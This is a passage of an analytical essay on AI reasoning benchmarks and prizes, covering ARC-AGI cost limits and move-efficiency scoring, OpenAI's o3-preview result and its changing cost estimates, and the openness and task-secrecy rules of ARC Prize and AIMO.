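On ARC-AGI-2, moving from the low to the medium setting adds about 9 points for $0.71 per task, while going from medium to high adds less than half a point for another $0.35. On ARC-AGI-1, the maximum setting costs more than twice as much as high and adds half a point, too little to distinguish from chance on 100 tasks.

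Readers can use such a table to apply their own cap. With a limit of $2 per task, the best ARC-AGI-2 score here is 62.2%, and with a limit of $3 it is 72.1%. Readers can also see how quickly the price of a given score falls. Land's 72.9%, at $38.99 per task, cost about 14 times as much as Opus 4.8's nearly equal score.

The plot is less reliable for comparing Kaggle entries with commercial models, because the cost of a Kaggle entry is ARC's valuation of the hardware, while the cost of a commercial model is a retail price that may include profit. A small difference in cost is therefore weak evidence of a difference in compute, though a hundredfold difference probably reflects one.

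### Scoring the number of moves

ARC-AGI-3 makes efficiency part of the score itself, but counts moves in a game instead of money. The system receives no instructions, so it has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. Each game has several levels that become harder. The measure, Relative Human Action Efficiency, compares the number of actions the system takes to complete a level with the number a person needs on a first attempt. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the formula for a completed level:

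level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

For a level that takes a person 10 actions, the scores are as follows.

| AI actions | Human actions ÷ AI actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.25 | 115% (the maximum) |
| 10 | 1 | 100% |
| 20 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 50 | 0.2 | 4% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1% |

Because of the squaring, a system that takes twice as many actions as the person loses three quarters of the points. The maximum stops one lucky shortcut from making up for poor play elsewhere. The equation in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the 1.15 before squaring, which would allow a score of 132%, but the paper's text also gives 115% as the maximum.

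The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. Suppose a system matches the human on the first two levels of a five-level game, takes twice as many actions on the next two and fails the last. Its score is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) ÷ 15 = 32%

A system that fails the last level of a game can score at most 10 ÷ 15, or 67%, for that game, however well it plays the other levels. The final result is the average over all games.

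Very different performances can get similar scores. A system that completes every level with twice as many actions as the human scores 25%, while one that matches the human on the first two levels and then gets stuck scores 20%. Someone who wants to know whether AI can finish the games at all would also need the number of completed levels.

The human standard also affects the score. For each level, ARC ranks the people who completed it by number of actions and uses the middle person as the standard, or the slower of the middle two if an even number of people completed it. According to ARC Prize's list of changes, the standard was previously the second-best person. Suppose four people took 8, 10, 16 and 30 actions. A system that took 20 actions would have scored 25% under the old rule but scores 64% under the current one.

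The middle player is still better than the average participant, because people who fail a level are left out of its standard. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated from ARC's records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

### What the score leaves out

ARC does not count reasoning, calls to software tools or internal retries as actions. A system could consider a thousand possible moves, vote among them and play one, and only that one would count as an action. The score penalises brute-force search only in the game itself, so a system that understands the rules well enough to simulate the game could search the simulation without losing any points.

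*ARC-AGI-3* describes the number of actions as a single measure of data, time, compute and risk. That is reasonable for data and risk, since each action reveals something about the game and may lose the game. But it is wrong for compute, because two systems that make the same moves get the same score even if one uses a thousand times as many tokens. One could defend the rule on the grounds that ARC does not penalize people for thinking either, but then the score compares how well people and machines learn from experience, not how much thinking or compute they need to do it.

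In practice, more moves still mean more compute, because a model has to run again for every move. To save money, ARC stops a system that takes more than five times the human number of actions on a level. The organisers consider the effect on scores negligible. This is true for that level, where a system that takes that many actions could earn at most 4%. But levels come in order, so if stopping ends the game, the system also can't attempt the later levels, which carry the most weight.

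### GPT-6 Astra and the status of the $10,000 limit

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% on the semi-private games for $26,098 with ARC's standard harness, and 99.9% for $18,817 with a harness that ARC calls the Provider Adapter. A harness is the software that passes each game screen to the model and returns its move. The standard harness keeps only the notes that the model chooses to carry forward, while the Provider Adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. Both costs are for a full run at retail prices.

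| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

More reasoning made the runs cheaper, whereas it had made Opus 4.8's runs on the puzzles more expensive. ARC says Astra's runs cost less because it finished the games in fewer actions, which required fewer calls to the model. With the standard harness, a $30,000 cap would have excluded the medium setting but admitted the best result.

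The harness made an even larger difference. OpenAI had raised the issue in July, when it tested an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the public games. At the time, ARC's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut output tokens to about a sixth. OpenAI had an interest in showing this, but ARC's own tests of Astra support the same conclusion.

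According to The Decoder, Chollet accepted different settings for different companies' models "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". That condition seems right, because a published cost depends on both the model and its harness. At the high setting, Astra cost more than twice as much with the standard harness as with the other one, and scored little more than half as high.

Astra's results also show that a system can use fewer moves than a person and still cost far more. R&D World reported that in a run at the maximum setting, Astra averaged 51.7% fewer moves per level than the human standard. Yet the 99.9% run cost about $342 per game. ARC paid its human testers $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, or between $13 and $21 per attempt. Astra therefore cost around 16 to 26 times as much per game as a person's attempt, although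 some of the human attempts failed.

Each of the eight runs in the table cost more than $10,000, and together they cost about $226,000. Six days after ARC published them, ARC Prize's leaderboard page still had a note that it showed only systems costing less than $10,000. In late November 2026, ARC's testing policy still ruled out any semi-private run above that amount. ARC has kept the limit in its written rules but has not consistently applied it to its own tests of leading models. The policy also keeps the $10,000 maximum for outside entries to the leaderboard, while Kaggle's hardware limits still apply to the prize.

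## OpenAI's o3 result of December 2024

In December 2024, ARC Prize tested an unreleased OpenAI model at two levels of compute, one within its $10,000 leaderboard limit and one far above it. OpenAI announced the model as o3 on December 20, at the last of its "12 Days of OpenAI" launches, where ARC's organisers presented the scores. The o3 that OpenAI released the following April is a different model, so ARC now calls the earlier one o3-preview.

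### The scores

ARC Prize tested o3 on 100 semi-private tasks and 400 public ones. At OpenAI's direction, it ran each set with six samples per task (low compute) and with 1,024 (high compute). ARC Prize calls the low-compute setting "high efficiency" and the high-compute setting "low efficiency".

| Tasks | Samples per task | Score | Tokens in the run | Tokens per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | 56,000 |
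| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | 56,000 |
| 400 public | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | 46,000 |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | 23,000 |

The last column divides the tokens by the number of tasks and samples to give the average tokens per attempt. On the semi-private set this average is the same at both settings, so the high-compute run made about 170 times as many attempts of the same length. In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell wrote that she understood these to be independent attempts from the same prompt, with the most common answer chosen. That fits the token counts, but OpenAI had said little about how the system worked.

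ARC's figure of "172 times the compute" holds only for the semi-private runs. If samples on the public set had been equally long at both settings, the high-compute run would have used about 19 billion tokens, twice the number ARC lists. Either the high-compute samples were much shorter, or OpenAI drew fewer than 1,024 samples, or the token count is incomplete.

On the semi-private set, the extra compute cut the share of unsolved tasks from 24.3% to 12.5%, or about 1.6 percentage points for each doubling of the number of samples. Greenblatt's GPT-4o system had gained about 3 points per doubling, but it started from a lower score, with more tasks left to solve.

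A score of 87.5% on 100 tasks has a standard error of about 3 points, so it is less than one standard error above the 85% target. A prize would depend on the measured score. But the result is only suggestive evidence that the model could reliably solve 85% of such tasks, and the 91.5% on 400 easier public tasks adds only a little.

### Why neither run could win the prize

ARC first estimated that o3's low-compute run was within the public leaderboard's $10,000 cost limit, and the run's score of 75.7% took first place. ARC reported the high-compute run's score of 87.5% but did not rank it because the run cost far more than the limit.

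First place there carried no prize money, and neither run met the conditions for the ARC Prize 2024 Grand Prize. As Mitchell pointed out, o3-preview could not attempt the private set because it ran only on OpenAI's servers.

| Condition | Low-compute run | High-compute run |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard: cost under $10,000 | Met at the first estimate | Not met |
| Grand Prize: 85% on the private set | Not tested; 75.7% on the semi-private set | Not tested; 87.5% on the semi-private set |
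| Grand Prize: 12 hours offline on Kaggle's machine | Not met | Not met |
| Grand Prize: public code | Not met | Not met |

Raising the cost limit would have put the high-compute run on the leaderboard, but it would not have brought OpenAI closer to the prize. Publishing the model would not have been enough either, because it needed too much compute for Kaggle's machine. Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 model aced a test of AI reasoning*, a repost of a New Scientist article, gives the prize's compute limit as about 10 cents per task, which is consistent with ARC valuing a 100-task run at $10. By ARC's first estimate, the low-compute run cost about $20 per task, 200 times the limit, although this compares a retail price with a hardware cost.

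Hardware speed is a fairer test. NVIDIA's winning entry in AIMO 2 generated at most 554 tokens a second. At that rate, the low-compute run would take about 17 hours and the high-compute run about four months. ARC's 2024 machine was slower, and o3-preview was presumably a much larger model than NVIDIA's.

The high-compute version might well have passed 85% on the private tasks too, had anyone been able to run it on them. ARC Prize had tested the best program from the 2020 contest on the semi-private set, where it scored 17%, close to its 20% on the private set. It scored 39% on the public set. One old program is weak evidence, but it suggests that the semi-private and private sets are about equally hard.

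### One run at three prices

Since o3-preview had no retail price, ARC estimated the cost by multiplying the number of tokens by an assumed price. Pfister and Jud (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, record ARC's first figure for the low-compute run as $2,012, which works out to $60 per million tokens. ARC has since changed the assumed price twice, each time using the price of another OpenAI model.

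| When ARC adopted the price | Price per million tokens | Low-compute run | High-compute run |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $60 | $2,010 | $342,000 |
| March 2025 | $600 (o1-pro) | $20,100 | $3.42 million |
| December 2025 | $80 (o3-pro) | $2,680 | $456,000 |

The low-compute run cost less than the $10,000 limit at the first price, more at the second and less again at the third, though its token count and score did not change. It exceeds the limit at any price above about $299 per million tokens. The high-compute run exceeds the limit at all three prices and would need a price below $1.75 per million tokens to qualify.

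ARC gave no cost for the high-compute run at first. According to Kowatek's article, OpenAI had asked the organisers not to publish the exact figure. They did publish the factor of 172, so readers could estimate the cost from that of the low-compute run. Pfister and Jud's figure of $346,000 for the high-compute run is 172 times $2,012. The programmer Simon Willison used the same method for the public set. The original ARC Prize table, as he quoted it that day, listed $6,677 for the low-compute run, from which he calculated about $1.15 million for the high-compute run. Because of the discrepancy described above, the token count that ARC now lists would put the cost at $570,000 at the same price per token.

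Knoop defended the switch to using o1-pro's price in a TechCrunch story that BusinessGhana reprinted. He thought o1-pro was a closer comparison because of the amount of test-time compute it used, but called the price a proxy. The switch may have counted some compute twice. If o1-pro's tokens are expensive because customers are also paying for extra attempts they never see, that price is wrong for a total that already includes every attempt. The same doubt applies to the later price of $80, which comes from another "pro" model, though the sums are smaller.

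ARC's current table still uses the old price for one run, the low-compute public run, which it lists at $66,772, or $167 per task. It lists the semi-private run at $26 per task, although the public run used fewer tokens per task. At $80 per million tokens, the public run would cost about $8,900.

That correction could put the entry over the $10,000 limit, depending on whether the limit covers both low-compute runs together or each one separately. In 2024 the leaderboard ranked systems on the public set and used the semi-private set to verify them. The two runs together cost about $8,700 at the first price and about $11,600 at the latest one, which is over the limit. ARC treated the semi-private run on its own as within budget, and ARC Prize's current testing policy also applies the limit to each run separately. On that reading, the low-compute run is well within the limit.

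### What the leaderboard showed

ARC revised its leaderboard in late March 2025, when it raised the price estimate. Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle* quoted a new note, which said that the chart showed only systems costing less than $10,000 to run and that o3 (high compute) was "notably missing". The low-compute run remained on the chart. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, looked at the chart on April 2 and reported that it listed that run at $200 per task (Ord, 2025). For 100 tasks that is $20,000, twice the limit stated in the note.

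ARC therefore left out one run because of its cost but showed another that was also too expensive by ARC's own estimate. Knoop told TechCrunch that ARC had kept the label "preview" on o3 because the price was uncertain. That uncertainty might justify keeping the low-compute run on the chart, since it had qualified under the earlier estimate, but ARC did not mention an exception in the note.

Ord thought the high-compute run had disappeared because its estimated cost had risen from $3,000 to $30,000 per task, which took it over a limit of $10,000 per task. Other commenters repeated this explanation, but it mixes up the two runs. The $10,000 limit applied to a whole run, and the high-compute run already cost about 34 times that amount at the original price. The price change took only the low-compute run over the limit.

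Later that month, ARC wrote that the low-compute result "was eligible" for the leaderboard, which was true under December's estimate but not under the one then in force. ARC seems to have dropped o3-preview from the chart by March 2026. A copy of the ARC-AGI-1 chart in Longterm Wiki's *ARC Prize* labels the released o3 at three settings but not o3-preview, although the low-compute run was by then back under the limit. The accompanying table may have kept it for longer. In September 2026, ARC Prize's leaderboard page still had a footnote about an ARC-AGI-2 score estimated from partial testing and o1-pro's price, which fits the 4% at $200 per task that ARC had reported for low-compute o3-preview.

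### A breakthrough or brute force?

Chollet, who wrote ARC's report on the test, called the result a genuine breakthrough. OpenAI's models had taken four years to improve from 0% on ARC-AGI-1 (GPT-3) to 5% (GPT-4o). He denied that o3-preview had merely applied brute force, and argued that GPT-4 could not have reached such scores with any amount of extra compute.

He argued that earlier language models retrieve and apply procedures they have already learned, which fails on a task that needs a new one. He thought o3-preview could build a new procedure by searching through many possible chains of reasoning, probably with another model judging which were promising. He said this was speculation. Mitchell quotes Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, who thought it was misguided to assume this kind of search. Lambert thought o3 could simply be one language model writing out its reasoning.

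Mitchell had written on Bluesky that solving the tasks by "brute-force compute defeats the original purpose", but she withdrew the term "brute-force" in her longer article. A brute-force search tries possibilities blindly, whereas here a trained model proposes plausible ones, which computer scientists call heuristic search. She still objected to the amount of computation, and wanted future contests to have stricter limits on time and cost, or separate categories for different amounts of compute. Pfister and Jud took a harsher view, arguing that ARC's simple format lets a system score highly by generating huge numbers of low-quality solutions, and that o3's score came from knowledge and computing resources, which do not amount to intelligence.

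The low-compute run is a good reply to them. With six samples per task, o3-preview solved 75.7% of the semi-private set, while GPT-4o had needed 2,048 programs per task to reach 43% in Greenblatt's system. Generating many answers could explain the 12 points that o3-preview gained between six samples and 1,024, but not the 75.7% it scored with six. But Greenblatt's result also counts against Chollet, because it shows that extra compute could greatly improve the results of a GPT-4 family model when a program was available to check the answers. Six samples was also not a small budget, since they used about 335,000 tokens per task.

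Chollet gave another reason to be careful about the score. He reported that a large combination of cheap Kaggle entries could already solve 81% of the private set, so ARC-AGI-1 was nearing the end of its usefulness. Kowatek's article wrongly describes this as many separate entries each scoring above 81%; the best single entry scored 55.5%.

Chollet did not claim that o3 had reached human-level general intelligence. Goldman (2024), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s new o3 ‘reasoning’ models begin the ‘next phase’*, quotes him calling it "a big milestone on the way towards AGI" and adding that it still failed a fair number of simple tasks. Even with 1,024 samples, o3 failed about 34 of the 400 public tasks, and ARC published three of them as examples of puzzles that people find easy. Chollet expected o3 to score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2.

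### The comparison with a person

Chollet estimated that a person would solve ARC tasks for about $5 each. At the price ARC first used, the low-compute run cost four times that per task, and the high-compute run nearly 700 times. He admitted that this was not yet economical, but expected costs to fall fast enough for such systems to compete with human work fairly soon.

Ord was much less optimistic. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), he put the cost at $3,000 per task for high-compute o3-preview and $3 for an untrained person, a factor of 1,000. Better algorithms had been cutting the compute needed by a factor of about three each year, and compute itself was getting about 1.4 times cheaper. Together, these would lower the cost by a factor of roughly four each year, or about 1,000 over five years. He concluded that OpenAI had shown what would be affordable in about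 2030, and that people were wrong to see the result as three months of progress since its previous model, o1. Costs fell much faster than this. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.0% on the same set for $0.67 per task.

His criticism of the comparison with o1 has held up better. The published chart had no point at which the two models cost the same. Low-compute o3-preview used more than ten times as much compute as the cheapest setting of o1, and high-compute o3-preview used more than 1,000 times as much, so some of the improvement must be due to the extra compute. Without tests at overlapping costs, nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much of it was.

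In January 2025, Ord thought o3-preview probably offered better performance for the money than o1. In April, after ARC had adopted the higher price, he wrote that it was barely above the trend for o1 and that he was less impressed. The only thing about the test that had changed was ARC's estimate of the price. The latest price moves o3-preview most of the way back to its January position on a chart of score against cost, which removes most of this reason for being less impressed.

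He also calculated that in the high-compute run, the model wrote about 43 million words per task, roughly the length of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. His ten-year-old child could solve the puzzles in about four minutes. The comparison illustrates how wasteful the high-compute setting was. With six samples, the model wrote about 250,000 words per task, still an enormous amount for a small puzzle.

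### Training on ARC tasks

OpenAI told ARC that it had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training set, or 300 of 400 tasks according to Mitchell. The training set is separate from the 400 public tasks in the results above, which ARC calls the public evaluation set, and has easier tasks.

Later descriptions are less exact. ARC's April 2025 article refers to 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset", and Ord refers to 75% of the public test set. If OpenAI had trained the model on the public evaluation tasks, its scores of 82.8% and 91.5% on them would mean little. The original report is more likely to be right, since ARC wrote it at the time of the test and Mitchell's count matches it.

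ARC publishes the training set for models to train on, and the critic Marcus, in *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, accepted that the test had followed the rules but objected to how OpenAI had presented it. A viewer of the announcement could easily think that the model had seen only a few examples, as a person would, when it had trained on hundreds of tasks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, added to the confusion by remarking that the company had not targeted the test. Marcus also complained that the charts made the jump from o1 to o3 look larger than it was by leaving out other groups' results, such as one from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that was about halfway between the two.

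Testing the same model without the ARC training would have settled the matter. ARC said in its report that it had not done this, and according to Marcus, Chollet agreed that it would have been the best comparison. It is therefore unknown how much of the 75.7% comes from those 300 tasks.

Training on the public tasks cannot easily explain o3-preview's whole score. The leading Kaggle entries of 2024 trained on the same tasks, usually with many artificial variations added, and the best reached 55.5%. But those entries used much smaller models on much weaker hardware, so the comparison does not show how well o3-preview would have done without the training.

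### The o3 that OpenAI released

OpenAI released o3 on April 16, 2025. Six days later, ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reported that o3 scored 41% on the semi-private set at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* compared these scores with the preview's 76% and 88%.

The two pairs of scores come from different systems and different kinds of setting. For o3-preview, "low" and "high" refer to the number of samples per task, while for the released o3, "low" and "medium" control how deeply the model reasons. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model, with less test-time compute and adjustments for chat and other products. It could read images, while the preview handled only text. According to The Decoder, the released model was also smaller and had a different architecture. OpenAI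 said it had not trained this model directly on ARC tasks, but ARC thought the model had probably been exposed to some of them because they are public.

Any of these changes, except perhaps the ability to read images, could plausibly have lowered the score, and ARC's test cannot separate their effects. The 53% is not a measure of how o3-preview would have scored without ARC training, because the model and the amount of compute also changed.

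Missing answers explain only a little of the gap. At the medium setting, the model returned answers for 93 of the 100 tasks, and ARC marked the other seven wrong. Even if all seven had been right, the score would have been 60%, well below the preview's 75.7%. At the high setting, the model answered only 37 tasks and got 82% of them right. This doesn't show that it matched the preview, because ARC found that answers that came back early were more often correct and that the missing tasks were generally harder. ARC left this run off the leaderboard because marking all the missing tasks wrong would have given a score of about 30%, lower than at the low setting.

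The released model still improved on older ones. ARC observed that systems writing a single chain of reasoning typically reached no more than about 30% on ARC-AGI-1, and o3 at medium, which people could buy, nearly doubled that. On ARC-AGI-2 it scored 2.9% at $2.52 per task. ARC had estimated that low-compute o3-preview would score 4% at $200 per task, though the $200 partly reflected the high price ARC was then using.

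Outsiders could examine the December result but not repeat it. ARC published the prompt and the model's attempts from its high-compute testing, and asked readers to work out why the model had failed some public tasks. OpenAI did not release o3-preview, and told ARC that the released o3 did not offer the same level of compute. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, told New Scientist that the full significance of the result would be clear only when somebody reproduced it with an open-source system.

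## Requirements that a winning model be open

The ARC Prize and AIMO both exclude closed models, however little compute they use. Both rules are meant to make the winning system available to the public after the contest, but they differ on what the winner must hand over and when.

### What ARC asks for

ARC Prize's 2026 rules require entrants to release all of their own code and methods under a permissive public domain licence, such as CC0 or MIT-0, which lets anyone copy, change or sell the work without crediting its author. Code that entrants borrow needs only an open-source licence that allows public sharing, such as Apache-2.0 or GPLv3. Both of these attach conditions; GPLv3 requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code. ARC needs the looser rule because entrants cannot give away rights they do not own, and many of them start from someone else's language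 model. Chollet and colleagues used the same licence terms in 2025.

Entrants also have to publish their solutions before they receive an official score on the private set. A team that already knew it had lost would have little reason to publish, and a team that knew it had won could compare the prize with the commercial value of its method. Teams can still decline to publish. MindsAI had the highest score in 2024 and did not publish its solution. Under the 2026 rules, a team that did the same would get no official private score.

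ARC was more lenient in its 2025 preview contest for ARC-AGI-3. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agents*, entrants could keep their methods secret while they competed, and only the winners had to publish. Entries closed just before midnight on August 10, and the deadline for publishing was 10 a.m. the next day. ARC Prize also let entries call closed models over the internet, so an entrant could publish all their own code and still depend on a model that nobody could download.

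Two rules prevent this in the main contest. The machine is offline, and even with a connection, the licence rule for borrowed work would arguably exclude a closed model because its owner does not offer it under an open-source licence.

ARC Prize uses the term "open source" more loosely for its leaderboard than for its prize contest, where the term covers the model as well as the software around it. The *Official Testing Policy* requires outside leaderboard entries to be open source, which means that everything needed to run the system must be public, "not just downloadable weights". But the policy also allows entries to call commercial models, as Poetiq's system did with Gemini, so only the software around the model has to be open.

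### What AIMO asks for

AIMO requires winners to have followed its "public sharing protocol" by the time they receive the award. Under that wording, but not under ARC's rule, a company could enter a secret model, learn that it had reached the standard, and only then decide whether the prize money was worth making the model public.

For the first progress prize, in 2024, AIMO Prize required teams to publish their code, methodology, data and model parameters. ARC's licence rule names only code and methods. With the data, other people can retrain the system or train a different one on the same examples. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* states that AIMO now also requires a detailed training report from participants, which the challenge's organisers pass on to researchers.

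These duties cover only the team's own work. NVIDIA could win AIMO 2 with a model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Base, and Nitarach could enter AIMO 3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, although neither Alibaba nor OpenAI has published the training data for those models.

AIMO's Kaggle rounds also set cut-off dates for base models, the existing models that entrants build on. Without a cut-off, a company could upset the contest by releasing a stronger model in the final week, and the prize might go to whoever swapped it in fastest. But the winning entry may already be behind the best public models when AIMO announces it.

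### Open-weight and fully open models

Anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model, study its parameters and train it further. They need a fully open model, whose makers also publish the training data and code, to search that data for a problem the model has solved, or to retrain the model without certain examples and see whether it still succeeds.

In June 2026, AIMO Prize (2026) announced a contest limited to fully open models, which was the strictest openness rule in either series. Entrants could build only on base models from three families: OLMo (Allen Institute for AI), SmolLM (Hugging Face) and Apertus (a group of Swiss public institutions). Experts graded the proofs for six IMO-style problems, and spectators could discuss the models' answers on Kaggle during the contest.

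This rule excludes the base models that NVIDIA used in AIMO 2 and Nitarach used in AIMO 3, but a winning model could still depend on secret data. Developers often train a model on solutions written by a stronger one, and the announcement does not mention whether entrants may do this. According to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, NVIDIA did so for its olympiad system and published the 414,890 examples it used for one stage of training. The proof attempts among them came from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose own training data is not public, so a researcher can read every example and still not know where DeepSeek's model learned the arguments.

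It is unclear who won. *Fields Model Day with AIMO Winners and Organisers* (2026), a notice from Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII) for an event on July 21, names Yi-Chia Chen of Waseda University as the winner of AIMO's "ProofPilot Prize". This may well have been a different prize, although the name would suit a proof-writing contest. The event took place less than four weeks after the announcement, which leaves little time for teams to train models and for experts to mark their proofs.

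### Can other people repeat the result?

Organisers ask for open models partly so that others can check the results. After OpenAI's experimental model reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 IMO problems, the company said it had no immediate plans to release anything that good at mathematics, as Willison recorded. Marcus complained in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* that neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind had said much about how they designed and trained their systems. Mathematicians could check the published proofs but could not find out how much compute the systems needed or how often they would succeed on a second attempt.

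Checking a score does not always require an open model. For its leaderboard, ARC Prize reruns entries that call closed models. The entrant supplies a notebook that runs with one click. ARC reads the code to make sure it does not record the tasks, signs up for the same commercial services, adds the semi-private tasks and runs the notebook. This is a good check, but ARC can repeat it only while the model's owner keeps offering the same model, a limit that does not apply to a downloaded copy.

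Some open models are also too large for most people to run. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, an open model, got full marks on the 2026 IMO problems when run inside open software that makes it review and revise its solutions. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at 4 bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about 18 H100 GPUs.

NVIDIA's olympiad system is somewhat easier to repeat, because the company published its compute use along with the model. The whole competition run took about 4,800 hours on GB200s, a newer NVIDIA chip, which would cost $24,000 to $48,000 at an assumed rent of $5 to $10 an hour. After 1,464 of those hours, the system had found all six proofs it submitted, so stopping there would cost less than a third as much. A university department could afford that, but an amateur probably couldn't.

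Full openness matters most when the test problems have already been published. A model can score well on such problems by reproducing solutions from its training data, and outsiders can investigate this properly only if they have that data. When the organisers write new problems and keep them secret until the test, the problems cannot be in the training data, so access to it adds less. Access can still help show whether a proof is original or closely copies an argument about a similar problem.

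### Keeping the tasks secret

A company could keep a copy of any task its model receives. To limit leaks from the semi-private set, ARC Prize requires companies to agree not to keep data, turns off web search, and plans to replace the test about once a year.

It also watches for leaks by comparing scores on the semi-private tasks with scores on the public ones, which any model may have seen in training. If the gap narrows, the semi-private tasks may have leaked. For ARC-AGI-1, ARC now accepts an outside entry's score if the two results are within 10 percentage points. Both o3-preview runs would have passed, with gaps of 7.1 and 4 points. The check becomes less useful as models improve, because two scores near 100% cannot be far apart, whether or not anything has leaked.

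Other organisers rely on contracts to keep even valuable problems private. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes a test built from ten research problems whose proofs had never appeared in public. The contributing mathematicians could discuss the problems with an AI system only if its provider had agreed to keep no data. Under such agreements, they tried the problems in April 2026 on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which solved none of them. The organisers would have had trouble finding out if a company had kept the problems anyway.

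Organisers can avoid most of the problem by using each question once. The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, a contest for school students, does this in its track for AI models. It gives registered organisations the tasks when the students begin each individual round, and bars them from passing the tasks on until a later date (IOAI, 2026). A leak after the round hardly matters, because nobody will compete on those tasks again.

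ARC would find this hard to copy, since its 2025 contest ran thousands of entries on the same hidden tasks over several months. Secrecy is therefore a strong reason for ARC to keep entries offline, but a much weaker one for a final in which each model attempts six new problems once. The AIMO Grand Prize could hold such a final. A better reason to hold it offline is that the organisers can see that nobody is helping the model, which they cannot do when it runs on its owner's servers.

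The need for secrecy also cannot justify requiring the winner to publish its model, because a company could in principle lend a closed model to the organisers, who would run it on an isolated machine and then delete it. Few companies would agree to this, since sharing the parameters would give the organisers a copy of the product.

### What has come of sharing

The winners of the early AIMO rounds shared useful material. ANP's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina* reports that Numina, which won in 2024, released its model, its training scripts and a collection of more than 800,000 problems with solutions. NVIDIA also planned to release its AIMO 2 data and models, and it still benefited from the work by using key data and techniques from the contest to train its commercial-scale model, Llama Nemotron Ultra.

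Entrants also shared work during a contest. Nitarach built on another AIMO 3 entrant's program and took one of the results for gpt-oss-20b from a third person's public notebook. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* depends on such sharing. It packages the best AIMO 3 systems so that outside researchers can run them, and calls for methods to distinguish models that reason robustly from those that rely on misleading patterns. Setting this task for closed models would require their owners' help.

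It is harder to show that the prizes caused the sharing. The clearest example of one group building on another's published work has little to do with either contest. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, an open-weight model that writes proofs, checks them and tries again. When NVIDIA prepared for the 2026 IMO, it took most of its training rewards from DeepSeek's design and modelled its proof search on the same system.

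A large prize could even make people share less. In November 2023, the month AIMO launched, Jason Rute, who works on AI for theorem proving, worried on the Lean forum that teams hoping for $10 million would stop publishing partial results to avoid helping their rivals (*AI Math Olympiad Prize*, thread opened by Renshaw, 2023). The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that, from what people at DeepMind had told him, companies were already holding back a lot of results.

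ARC has since partly addressed this problem. In 2026 it added two prizes during the ARC-AGI-3 contest, in June and September, for the best solutions that teams had already made open source. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) announced the first, worth $37,500. A team with a good chance at the much larger final prize might still wait to publish, but other teams can win money for publishing while their rivals can still use the work.

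### Leaving out the strongest systems

Rute also foresaw the most common complaint about these rules. He imagined that a technology company's system might win an IMO gold medal but not count because parts of it were proprietary, and that teams would rush to reproduce the result in public the next year. He added that perhaps this would be fine, and Renshaw thought it sounded like a good outcome.

Events have followed this prediction closely. Two companies reached gold-medal scores with closed models in July 2025, and NVIDIA did so with a public one in July 2026. People who looked only at AIMO's prizes would have learned a year late that AI could do this, so the prizes have a serious defect as an early warning. Greenblatt made much the same objection to ARC's rules in 2024.

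A prize that only open models can win doesn't show what closed models can do. Organizers can easily fix this without changing who gets the money by adding a separate leaderboard for closed models, as ARC did. The leaderboard shows what the leading companies can do, while the prize still measures what anyone can download and run. The openness requirement is misleading mainly when people take an unwon prize as evidence that no AI system can do the task.

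### Has anyone won the AIMO Grand Prize?

Nobody seems to have won the $5 million Grand Prize, which requires a gold-medal standard in an AIMO-approved competition and public sharing. According to a notice from NII, AIMO awarded just over $2.5 million in prizes in its 2026 season, about half the Grand Prize. The notice came out before the results of the 2026 IMO, so it does not rule out a later award. But NVIDIA, which has the best claim, does not mention an AIMO award in the abstract of its September paper or in its account of the result. AIMO does not appear to have announced any change to the main conditions, though the published version dates from 2024 and leaves a good deal undefined.

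IMO contestants can earn 7 points on each of six problems, or 42 in all. The table compares the main AI results with AIMO's conditions.

| System | Score | Who graded it | What is public | Conditions not met or in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's experimental model, IMO 2025 | 35 | Former IMO medallists, for OpenAI | Proofs only | Sharing; approved competition |
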